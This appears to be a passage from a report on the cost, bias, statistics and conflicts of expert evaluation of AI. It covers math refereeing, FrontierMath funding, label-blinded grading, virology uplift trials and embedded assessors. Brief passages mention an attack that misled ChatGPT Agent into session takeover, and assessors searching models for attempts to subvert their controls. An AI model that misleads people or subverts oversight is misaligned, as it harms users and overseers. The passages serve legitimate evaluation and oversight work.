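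HealthBench's physicians had to write their rubrics only once. First Proof, by contrast, has to find referees again for every new system, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős*. The broadcasters also need journalists again for each new system, and those journalists sometimes took hours to check one answer. If each answer took two hours on average, repeating the study would take about 680 working days.

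### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, two days before First Proof's referees met in Pittsburgh, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced on 372 open mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that computing at between $100 and $1,000.

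At First Proof's pace of 1.5 person-days per manuscript, reading the 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 days, or five years for one person with no other duties. With three referees per problem, as First Proof had in June, the 372 problems would need more than 1,100 referees. Both figures are probably far too low, because First Proof limited solutions to 12 pages, while one of OpenAI's papers, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, has 199. If reading time grows in proportion to length, that paper alone would take at least 25 days.

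The work also can't be spread evenly among mathematicians, because only a few specialists can referee any one result. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Henry Wilton listed three results he cared about and said there were at least ten more. He expected reading and digesting the proofs to take months, and found the writing wildly uneven.

No journal refereed the manuscripts before they appeared. OpenAI did consult an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton about how to release results, and drew on its recommendations. The company relied on computer checking for many of the proofs and left readers to examine the rest. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an outside guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without a computer-checked version "could have issues".

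OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two had borrowed from it. Such dependence between papers gives referees more to check. The 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers relies on two other new results from the same release, so anyone checking it by hand has three papers to read.

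By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs. If each repair affected one manuscript, the repairs and withdrawals together affected 17 manuscripts, or 2.4%. This figure is not an error rate, because nobody had read most of the papers closely in four days. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in research mathematics and that repaired proofs still count as proofs.

They report that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, which a computer can check. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. OpenAI was still adding formal proofs after the release, so the two counts may refer to different days, or one may count problems and the other manuscripts. Either way, people still had to check more than half of the results. If 58% of the 372 problems needed a referee, the refereeing would take about 330 person-days even at First Proof's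 pace.

### What a proof checker can take over

A proof checker completely replaces one part of refereeing, the search for gaps in a proof. When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms. It can also be more reliable than people. Quanta Magazine reports that the company Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups. All were minor and correctable, but referees had let them through.

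However, the checker only verifies proofs of the formal statement it receives. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If somebody translates it into Lean and forgets "greater than 2", the number 2 becomes a counterexample, and the checker will correctly accept a one-line disproof that doesn't settle the actual conjecture. A person who knows the problem has to read the formal statement and confirm that it is the intended one.

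Real cases are less obvious. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an AI agent that attempted a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős about "density", a word with several technical definitions. The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and the question remained open under a third. A check in Lean can't determine which definition Erdős meant.

Leech and colleagues report that four days after OpenAI's release, nobody had confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. Checking this is a much smaller job than refereeing the proofs. The formal statement of the zeta function result is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard library, so a number theorist who only wants to check correctness can read it in minutes and skip the 199 pages. Understanding why the theorem is true still requires reading them.

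Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester used this division of labour in their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, which consists of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. An AI system gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A program confirms that the submitted theorem is identical to a trusted copy, then replays every step of the proof.

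Experts do nearly all their work at the start. Fifty of the 68 formal statements came from an existing public library. Epoch AI produced the other 18 automatically, and Bloom reviewed each one. Testing another model costs at most $20,400 in computing and, unlike in First Proof, takes no referee time.

GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the conjectures, and the other four models tested solved none. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), AI systems or people had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release. Future models may train on those solutions, so Epoch AI will have to exclude the solved conjectures when it compares those models. This kind of test therefore also becomes less useful over time, although more slowly than a batch of First Proof problems.

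The method can understate a model's mathematical ability. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, perhaps because the standard library lacks a well-known result that the argument needs. Computers are getting better at translating arguments into Lean, though. In May, Meta published an automatic formalisation of 26 textbooks that experts found full of errors. In September, Anthropic needed 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November it could do it in 30 hours.

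Few other fields have anything like Lean. Nobody can state "this advice is safe for this patient" formally and prove it from axioms, and the same is true of claims that a translation is faithful or a news summary is fair. Programs can do parts of the work, such as counting the links in an answer, and software developers have long used automatic tests. But a broadcaster can't avoid using its journalists' time by waiting for a better checker.

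### Which people, which tasks, which products

Experts have limited time, so every project relies on a small selection of them to judge a small selection of tasks on a few products. A project can match one of these selections well to what the reader cares about and another badly.

The choice of people matters most where competent judges differ. Singapore's event had 54 specialists from nine countries, an average of six per country. Suppose one in five people in a country would recognise a certain slur. A random group of six would then have about a 26% chance (0.8 to the sixth power) of including nobody who recognised it. The organisers did not choose the specialists at random. Specialists in linguistics or sociology probably know more about prejudice than their neighbours do but may have experienced less of it.

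In mathematics, the judges' backgrounds matter less for the verdict, since whether a proof has a gap doesn't depend on where the judge is from, but they still affect which problems are chosen. Of the 17 people who contributed First Proof's June problems, 11 worked in the United States and the other six in Canada, France, Germany, Poland and Switzerland. These contributors then suggested the referees. A field that is strong in Japan or India but little studied in the United States could easily be missing from both groups. FrontierMath Erdős depends on the taste of one person, Bloom, who freely admits this. Seven of its 68 problems concern Sidon sets (sets of whole numbers in which all the sums of pairs are different), a favourite topic of both Erdős and Bloom.

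The choice of tasks can change a score more than the choice of model does. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of First Proof's ten problems in October but only two of Bloom's 68. For First Proof, it wrote in ordinary prose, had web search, and worked on problems that people had already solved in a few pages. Bloom's were questions that specialists had failed to solve, and the model had to work on them offline and write in Lean. Either result alone would give a reader a badly distorted idea of the model.

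The subject mix has a similar effect within a single test. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam. A model that answers 60% of the mathematics questions and 40% of the others would score 48% overall. If only a tenth of the questions were on mathematics, the same model would score 42%. Neither mix is right for everybody, and a chemist would do better to look at the score on the chemistry questions than at the total.

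Organisers who want to spend less on grading also tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems accepts only problems whose solutions a fairly simple program can check, because grading papers by hand is slow and error-prone. Adamczewski and Bloom object that most open problems call for a general proof and don't fit this format. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their checking programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions. OpenAI's 372 problems are even less typical, since they are only the ones on which its model had some success. Leech and colleagues put the number it attempted at about 4,000, so the published papers leave out more than 90% of the attempts.

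Outsiders mostly test the products they can get. The broadcasters used free assistants with default settings, which suited a study of ordinary audiences, but the results are not much use to a newsroom with a paid subscription. First Proof required publicly available models and published code, which excluded the internal model behind OpenAI's October release and any company unwilling to reveal its harness. A regulator worried about what laboratories hold back would want to test these excluded systems.

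### How much ten problems can show

Even a perfectly chosen sample can mislead if it is small. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true success rate about 95% of the time. The textbook version works badly for small tests. For nine successes out of ten it runs from 71% to 109%. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, avoids impossible values. For a success rate *p* on *n* problems, it runs between the two values of

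(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96. ProofCouncil's nine out of ten in October gives an interval from about 60% to 98%, and GPT-6 Astra's seven out of ten gives 40% to 89%. The ranges overlap so much that the scores alone can't show that the harness is better than the model it is built on.

Both systems worked on the same ten problems, though, and comparing them problem by problem removes some of the uncertainty. Separate intervals allow for the chance that one system got an easier set. When the problems are the same, only those that one system solved and the other failed help show which is better. If one system solves 90 of 100 problems and another solves 80, their Wilson intervals overlap, at 83–94% and 71–87%. But if the stronger system solved everything the weaker one did and ten more, all ten disagreements would favour it. If the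 systems were equally good, that would happen about once in a thousand tests.

In October there were too few disagreements for this to help much. ProofCouncil failed one problem and GPT-6 Astra failed three. If ProofCouncil's failure was among those three, the systems disagreed on two problems, both in ProofCouncil's favour, which would happen by luck a quarter of the time. If it was a different problem, they disagreed on four, and ProofCouncil was right on three of them. It would do at least that well by luck 31% of the time. The extra $1,852 spent on ProofCouncil may well have bought two more correct proofs, but ten problems are too few to tell.

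All these calculations treat the problems as a random draw from a larger pool, but nobody drew them that way in any of the six cases. First Proof selected problems that had short proofs, had not appeared in public and were too hard for several models in trials. An interval of 60% to 98% therefore doesn't describe ProofCouncil's chance of proving a result that a mathematician needs in her own work. More problems of the same kind would narrow the interval without making it more relevant to that work.

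To measure a success rate that applies to a whole pool of problems, an organiser would have to define the pool first, for example as every lemma in the papers that a group of departments finishes next year, and then choose problems from it at random. Measuring a success rate near 90% to within five percentage points would take about 140 problems. At First Proof's June pace, refereeing one system's answers to them would take about 215 person-days, or $215,000 at the assumed rate of $1,000 a day. The laboratory might well have replaced the model by the time the referees finished.

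## Incentives and conflicts of interest

Expert evaluation is expensive, so organisers often take money from the companies whose models they test. The experts may also earn fees from those companies or fear for their jobs, and organisers need publicity to raise money for the next round. These incentives give readers a reason to ask whether an error would probably favour the model or count against it, and whether the test's design would have revealed it, though they don't make a finding false.

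### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of new, unpublished problems written by professional mathematicians. The best models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said the model had solved more than 25%. A new version of the FrontierMath paper released the same day acknowledged OpenAI's support, which the four earlier versions had not mentioned.

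Contributors to FrontierMath signed confidentiality agreements and avoided using email or shared online editors to keep the problems secret, but many did not know that OpenAI was paying for the work and could read most of it. An Epoch contractor objected in January 2025 in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and Fortune (2025) covered the dispute on 21 January.

Epoch's contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some mathematicians that a laboratory was paying, but not which one. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post and wrote that Epoch "should have negotiated harder" for the right to tell contributors.

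Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all the solutions except those to a holdout set of 50 problems, which Epoch was still preparing. (Testers keep a holdout set back to check whether scores on the other problems can be trusted.) Epoch could test any company's models, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. The contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that the sponsor was an AI company. The terms explain why Epoch did not name OpenAI, but not why so many contributors had no idea that any AI company was involved.

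OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. It has also said it did not use them to guide o3's development. Commenters on the post pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it, by scoring many experimental versions of a model and keeping the best. Suppose ten versions would each solve 25% of such problems in the long run. On a test of 237 problems, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. If the results were independent, the highest of the ten scores would on average be about four points above 25%.

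When OpenAI announced o3's score, nobody outside the company had checked it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. Epoch published its results on 18 April 2025, and o3 scored lower than OpenAI had claimed, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. A different harness, model version or set of problems could explain the gap, so it isn't evidence of cheating.

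The holdout set provides a more direct check. By 2026, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the main set (Tiers 1–3) and 28 of the 48 in the hardest set (Tier 4). The table combines results from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model and problem set | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it does not |
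|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

In GPT-5.2 Pro's results, Epoch found no sign of tuning to the problems OpenAI holds, and neither of the GPT-5.4 Pro differences was statistically significant. These findings are reassuring but not conclusive. On Tiers 1–3, the ten-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no advantage to one of 25 points. On Tier 4, the held-out problems may be easier, which would hide an advantage. Comparing a competing model's scores on the same two groups of problems would help show whether one group is easier, because the competitor has seen neither group's solutions.

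OpenAI funded the benchmark but did not keep the lead on it. Mantell and Stewart reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first in June 2026, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

Epoch has since changed its practice. In Epoch AI's *Funders*, it commits to disclosing sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and says it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. A grant from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences supported its newer collection of unsolved problems. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch alone owns that collection, and anyone may buy the programs that check the answers. Only OpenAI had bought them by July 2026.

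### Do experts favour human work?

Experts can have reasons to favour a model or to mark it down. They may want future work from the laboratory that built it, but a translator or therapist who grades AI output may also be grading a system that could replace them. Researchers have tested whether judges favour human work by showing them the same texts labelled as human or AI-written.

*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) describes an experiment using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial story in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote the story in 30 of those styles, and 556 people chose whether Queneau's or GPT-4's version fitted each style better. The researchers randomly assigned them to see correct author labels, no labels or swapped labels. They ran the same test on 13 AI models. The table shows how often each group chose the AI version.

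| Judges | Correct labels | No labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 47.8% | 55.3% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 29.8% | 49.4% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels raised people's preference for the AI text by 13.7 percentage points. Respect for Queneau may explain some of this increase, since the labels named a celebrated author and GPT-4. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias with neutral labels, but they tested those only on AI models.

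The AI models' bias towards work labelled as human was much larger than the human judges', at 34.3 points, although the models have no livelihood to protect. Such a preference therefore does not by itself show that a judge is acting out of self-interest. Replacing human graders with AI ones would not remove the bias either, so an organiser would do better to hide the labels.

People training for a threatened profession show a similar tendency. In *Human or machine?*, Cao and Zhou (2026) gave 60 master's students in translation two Chinese texts to rate and correct, one labelled as human translation and the other as AI translation, with the labels swapped for half the students. The students gave lower ratings and made more corrections when a text was labelled as AI, even when the translations were equally good. They may have been defending their future jobs, or they may have learned from experience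 to distrust machine translation.

Other studies find that authorship labels have little or no effect on ratings. *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* reports that students rated exam questions lower when the label credited ChatGPT, but every group's average relevance rating was between 5.64 and 6.00 on a seven-point scale. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable effect on ratings of short fiction, although readers assumed that stories labelled as human-written had taken far longer to write.

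*Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, a small hospital study by Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), also found no difference in ratings. Five physicians gave AI answers a median of 4 out of 5 whether or not they knew the source. But in the round where they knew the source, they had written the prompts themselves, and the clinical questions differed between rounds, so the study can't isolate the effect of that knowledge.

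Studies in which judges guess the author are easy to misread as evidence of bias. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025), 43 Swedish mental health clinicians compared unlabelled advice from GPT-4 and from newspaper experts. They guessed the author correctly 45% of the time, no better than chance, yet about 94% preferred the advice they believed an expert had written. They may have been biased toward experts, or they may have decided which advice was better and then assumed an expert wrote it. *When ELIZA meets therapists* reports the same pattern, with the highest ratings for ChatGPT responses that participants mistook for a therapist's. Only experiments that assign the labels at random can separate the two explanations.

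Blind grading can lead experts to judge against their own interests. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) draws on interviews with 21 writers who had taken part in blind comparisons of human and AI passages. The writers could not deliberately favour human work because they did not know which passage was human. When they learned that they had preferred an AI passage, many lost confidence in their own taste, and they came to see AI as a threat to their livelihoods.

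Blinding can also fail when evaluators recognise a model's answers without seeing a label. In a German study, *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three doctors compared answers from physicians and ChatGPT to 70 questions about medicines. They recognised ChatGPT's answers at least 98.6% of the time, perhaps because its median answer was 186 words long, compared with 77 for the physicians. They almost always preferred the physicians' answers. They were probably right, since the old version tested, GPT-3.5, made serious mistakes, but blinding did not rule out bias.

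AI text is often hard to recognise. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of studies on recognising AI text, includes one in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. Organisers can check their blinding by asking judges to guess the source and publishing how often the judges were right. This would be useful at WMT, where human translations came first or tied in five of the six language pairs that professionals judged. The human translators' greater skill is the most likely explanation, but judges who recognised and favoured a fellow translator's work could produce the same result.

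Judges also have an interest in finishing quickly, and they can now do so by letting an AI do the work. To guard against this, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) required written reasons for each choice, ran them through an AI detector and excluded anyone who had used AI to write them.

### Organisers and hard tests

A test that models fail badly gets more attention than one they pass, and an organiser's next grant may depend on that attention. The broadcasters' headline figure of 45% of answers, for instance, drew more attention than the 17% with factual errors would have. Sponsors may also want a difficult test, because low scores leave plenty of room for the next model to improve.

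FrontierMath's history shows why it is hard to tell good planning from chasing difficulty for its own sake. According to Scientific American, Glazer had found by April 2025 that OpenAI's o4-mini could solve about 20% of the problems, and moved on to a harder fourth tier. OpenAI had already commissioned harder problems. The organisers were right to prepare early, because a little over a year later the best model solved 87% of the easier tiers. At the time, though, four-fifths of the existing problems were unsolved, so Epoch might have seemed to want harder problems only because they were harder.

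Organisers can also protect a test's reputation by explaining away models' successes. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve a particular Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. This is a fair reason to be less impressed, but when an organiser gives such a reason only after a model has succeeded, readers can't easily tell it from an excuse.

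Epoch AI listed in advance reasons why a solution to one of its unsolved problems might deserve less credit, such as an existing result that supplies most of the solution, a huge computer search, or a checking program that accepts something the mathematician did not intend. The mathematicians also rated the importance of each problem before any model had solved it. They had better incentives than the question writers for Humanity's Last Exam, who earned prizes and authorship only if models failed, because they proposed problems they wanted solved. A company that buys the checking programs must tell the mathematicians about a success, and they share the right to publish it.

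### Laboratories

Developers who know how a test will be scored can tune a system to it even when the questions are secret. The clearest example is Shy-hunyuan-MT, whose developers trained it using metrics similar to WMT's. WMT scored the same translations with both metrics and human judges, so it could show that the system did less well with the judges.

Laboratories also choose which results to advertise and when. OpenAI presented o3's score four months before Epoch published a lower one, and by then newer OpenAI models were already doing better than o3. An outside evaluator can shorten that delay by testing a model before release, as Epoch did with GPT-5.4, but only with the developer's permission.

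No developer in the six cases is documented to have cut off access because of criticism. Evaluators may still withhold criticism to avoid losing access, which would be hard to detect. Contracts that restrict what they can say are easier to document. FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety research organisation, explains in *We are committed to transparency* that confidentiality agreements often prevent it from commenting on its tests of unreleased models. It refuses any agreement that would stop it from commenting freely on public models, and has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. Evaluators working for a government also need the right to publish, as the unpublished American red-teaming report shows.

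### Comparing the remedies

Only some of the usual remedies have much evidence behind them:

| Remedy | Support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blind grading | Experiments with randomly assigned labels | Judges may recognise AI work |
| Private test sets | Comparisons with held-out problems | Outsiders can't look for errors |
| Pre-registration | Individual cases | Researchers can still change the plan |
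| Disclosure | Mostly argument | Readers can't tell how far a score is off |
| Pooled or capped funding | Argument | One donor may still dominate |
| Jury with opposed interests | Argument | Biases may not cancel out |

Keeping a test set private can hide its errors as well as its answers. In June 2026, 19 months after announcing FrontierMath, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones across all tiers. Scores rose for all models, but the ranking stayed similar. If the problems had been public, other mathematicians would probably have found many of these errors sooner, but developers could also have trained on the problems. As a compromise, Epoch publishes 12 problems and keeps the rest private.

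Pre-registration means publishing a study's plan before collecting the data. In the Swedish study, Franke Föyen and colleagues had calculated that they needed 64 participants, but they stopped at 43 for lack of time and money and adjusted their analysis. Readers can take these changes into account because the original plan is public. An organiser of an AI test could likewise publish the pass mark and the headline measure before any model takes the test.

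Disclosure matters most to the people whose work a sponsor will use. If Epoch had named OpenAI as the sponsor at the start, some mathematicians might have declined to contribute. Disclosure helps readers of the final score less, because knowing that a sponsor has seen most of the answers doesn't tell them how many points to subtract. Penalising people who disclose can encourage others to keep quiet. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) describes this problem for research papers, which AI reviewers rated lower when the authors disclosed that AI had done all the work. Evaluators might become reluctant to disclose funding if critics dismissed every sponsored test.

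Some organisations limit how much they depend on developers. FAR.AI caps revenue from commercial AI developers at 10% of its total, while First Proof accepts donations from competing companies and restricts how it spends them. Nobody has shown that 10% is a safe limit or that rival donors keep each other in check. Turning to philanthropy can also replace one dependence with another. More than 90% of the donations for which Epoch lists an amount came from Coefficient Giving, which doesn't sell AI models but would be hard for Epoch to replace.

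A jury of people with opposed interests, such as translators and developers of translation software, gives fair average scores only if their biases cancel out. If one judge gives human work ten extra points and another gives AI work only two, the average still favours human work by four. WMT comes closest to such a jury, since its judges have come from companies, universities and translation agencies. In 2025, however, different groups mostly judged different languages, so their interests could not balance within a single ranking. An organiser could test such a jury cheaply by giving translators and developers the same unlabelled answers and comparing their scores.

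Some researchers reply that almost no one has the necessary expertise without also having a stake. Krichevsky and colleagues argue something similar about their own study, in which the three evaluators were also authors. They say that only people directly involved in the study could provide the range of experience it needed, and that dual roles are acceptable if researchers disclose them and use rigorous methods.

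The reply is persuasive about general interests, since almost every doctor has some stake in how AI changes medicine, and excluding them all would leave nobody able to spot a dangerous dose. It is less persuasive when an evaluator has a stake in one particular result. The Hannover researchers could have asked clinical pharmacologists at another hospital, who would have had similar training and the same worries about AI but no stake in the paper. First Proof did something similar with its outside referees.

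## How laboratories use expert findings

Even a sound report from an evaluator with no stake in the result has no effect until the laboratory acts on it. The laboratory may fix the reported flaw, train the model on the test, publish the score in a system card (the report it releases with a model) or consider the finding when deciding whether to release the model. Outsiders can track some of these uses much more easily than others.

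### Repairs, training, system cards and release decisions

Laboratories tend to fix flaws in ordinary software fastest. In September 2025, OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that misled the model could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day. Unwanted model behavior is harder to fix, because engineers usually can't trace it to a faulty line of code. At DEF CON in 2024, the judges responded to a model's invented legal advice by adding a warning to the model card.

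Experts can also persuade a laboratory to change its own tests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download, it trained versions of them to perform dangerous tasks so it could estimate the worst a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such work, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. Their advice changed the final procedure, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

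An outside review had a similar effect on a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February 2026. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its original review and another updated for the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version of the report.

Developers can train a model toward a test without copying its questions, as Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers did by training on WMT-style metrics. Such training may really improve the model, but the model's score is then no longer independent evidence of the improvement. OpenAI's published contract excerpts restrict what assessors may disclose, but don't cover whether OpenAI may train on the assessors' test questions.

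The public record of an outside test is usually a passage in a system card. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit focused on AI risks, OpenAI said that METR and others had tested early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for release. OpenAI also said it reports their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves the company to decide what is relevant.

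The effect of expert findings on release decisions is the hardest to trace. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited specialists to work through their own biological scenarios with a version of each model that refuses nothing. The specialists scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI included the scores in its release assessment. As a precaution, it launched ChatGPT Agent with the safeguards it reserves for models with "High" biological capability. In its account of the exercise, OpenAI doesn't say what scores would have changed its decision.

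### From virology questions to a risk decision

Those specialists gave opinions about how useful the model was, while the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) produces a score. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) introduced the test, which has 322 questions written by virologists about practical laboratory problems. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on parts of the test tailored to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts within their own fields.

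The experts may have known a good deal despite their low average, because each question lists several statements and an answer counts only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Suppose there are five statements and someone judges each correctly 74% of the time. If the judgements are independent, that person gets the whole question right only 22% of the time (0.74 to the fifth power). Someone who judges each statement correctly 85% of the time gets the whole question right 44% of the time, so a modest advantage in knowledge can double the score.

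Laboratories cite the VCT when they assess biological risk, and OpenAI lists it among the outside tests of GPT-5. Not all laboratories use it the same way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results only for questions without images and warns against treating them as results for the full test. It also uses a companion test on human pathogens. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind both tests, reports that a score of 31% on the companion test beats the median expert. That comparison is loose because each expert answered questions in their own speciality, while a model answers questions from all of them.

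An AI laboratory worried about misuse needs to know whether its model's knowledge would let an untrained person do something they couldn't do before. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks to complete without human guidance over 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. Everyone had first taken a four-hour course in using such models.

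The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference on any single task.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A VCT question contains an expert's description of the problem, including the details that matter. A novice at the bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it properly, judge whether the advice makes sense and carry it out by hand. Hong and colleagues also found that the models often got important details wrong in one of the core tasks. Participants with AI asked for materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

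The trial was also too small to rule out a useful amount of help. Only nine people finished the core tasks. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect more than half the time. The confidence interval runs from a reduction of about three quarters to a 2.6-fold increase.

Other measures pointed to some benefit. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of them reached the step. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that the success rate with AI was about 1.4 times the rate without it, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main comparison, which they had registered in advance.

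A high VCT score is evidence that a model can correctly answer questions about laboratory practice that many specialists would get wrong. That is a good reason to test the model further and add safeguards in the meantime, but it doesn't show that a novice could succeed with the model's help. The trial is evidence that mid-2025 models did not greatly increase what beginners completed in eight weeks. It doesn't show that late-2026 models are equally limited, or that a trained scientist would gain nothing from them. It also doesn't show that safeguards are unnecessary, because a small increase in the number of capable people could matter a great deal when the possible harm is catastrophic.

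The trial is also a reason to be cautious about specialists' forecasts of how much a model would help a novice. Over the weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did.

A laboratory can run the VCT on a new model before release, but a trial takes months. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. The VCT is most useful for ruling out danger, since a model that failed nearly every question would probably be a poor guide for a novice. Leading models now outscore the specialists, so the VCT can rarely rule out danger, and laboratories need trials more than before.

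### Vetoes, redactions and delays

Outsiders can influence a model's release only if they see the model beforehand, and laboratories grant this access by contract. Under the terms OpenAI published in November 2025, assessors could receive early versions of a model and, where necessary, versions with fewer safeguards. They signed confidentiality agreements and needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors regardless of the result, though some decline payment. Most information stops being confidential after two years, but by then the model is usually obsolete.

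Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, working only from Anthropic's internal report. Under its older terms, Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it did neither.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a closer arrangement with METR, whose staff became embedded assessors. These are outside evaluators who have continuing access inside a laboratory under agreed terms. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and much the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

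OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations. Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and Goodfire will study the models' internal workings.

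The arrangements differ most in who controls publication:

| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contracts | Early models, some with fewer safeguards | OpenAI must approve |
| Anthropic's older terms with METR | An internal risk report | Anthropic may veto or redact |
| METR inside Anthropic | Internal tools and private data | No veto, but Anthropic may require redactions |
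| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions and must confirm what employees say |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

A veto can hide the fact that an evaluator found anything. Redactions are less damaging if the evaluator can say where they are and how much they matter, as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are all allowed to do. But redactions can still leave readers with a verdict and little evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its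 main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

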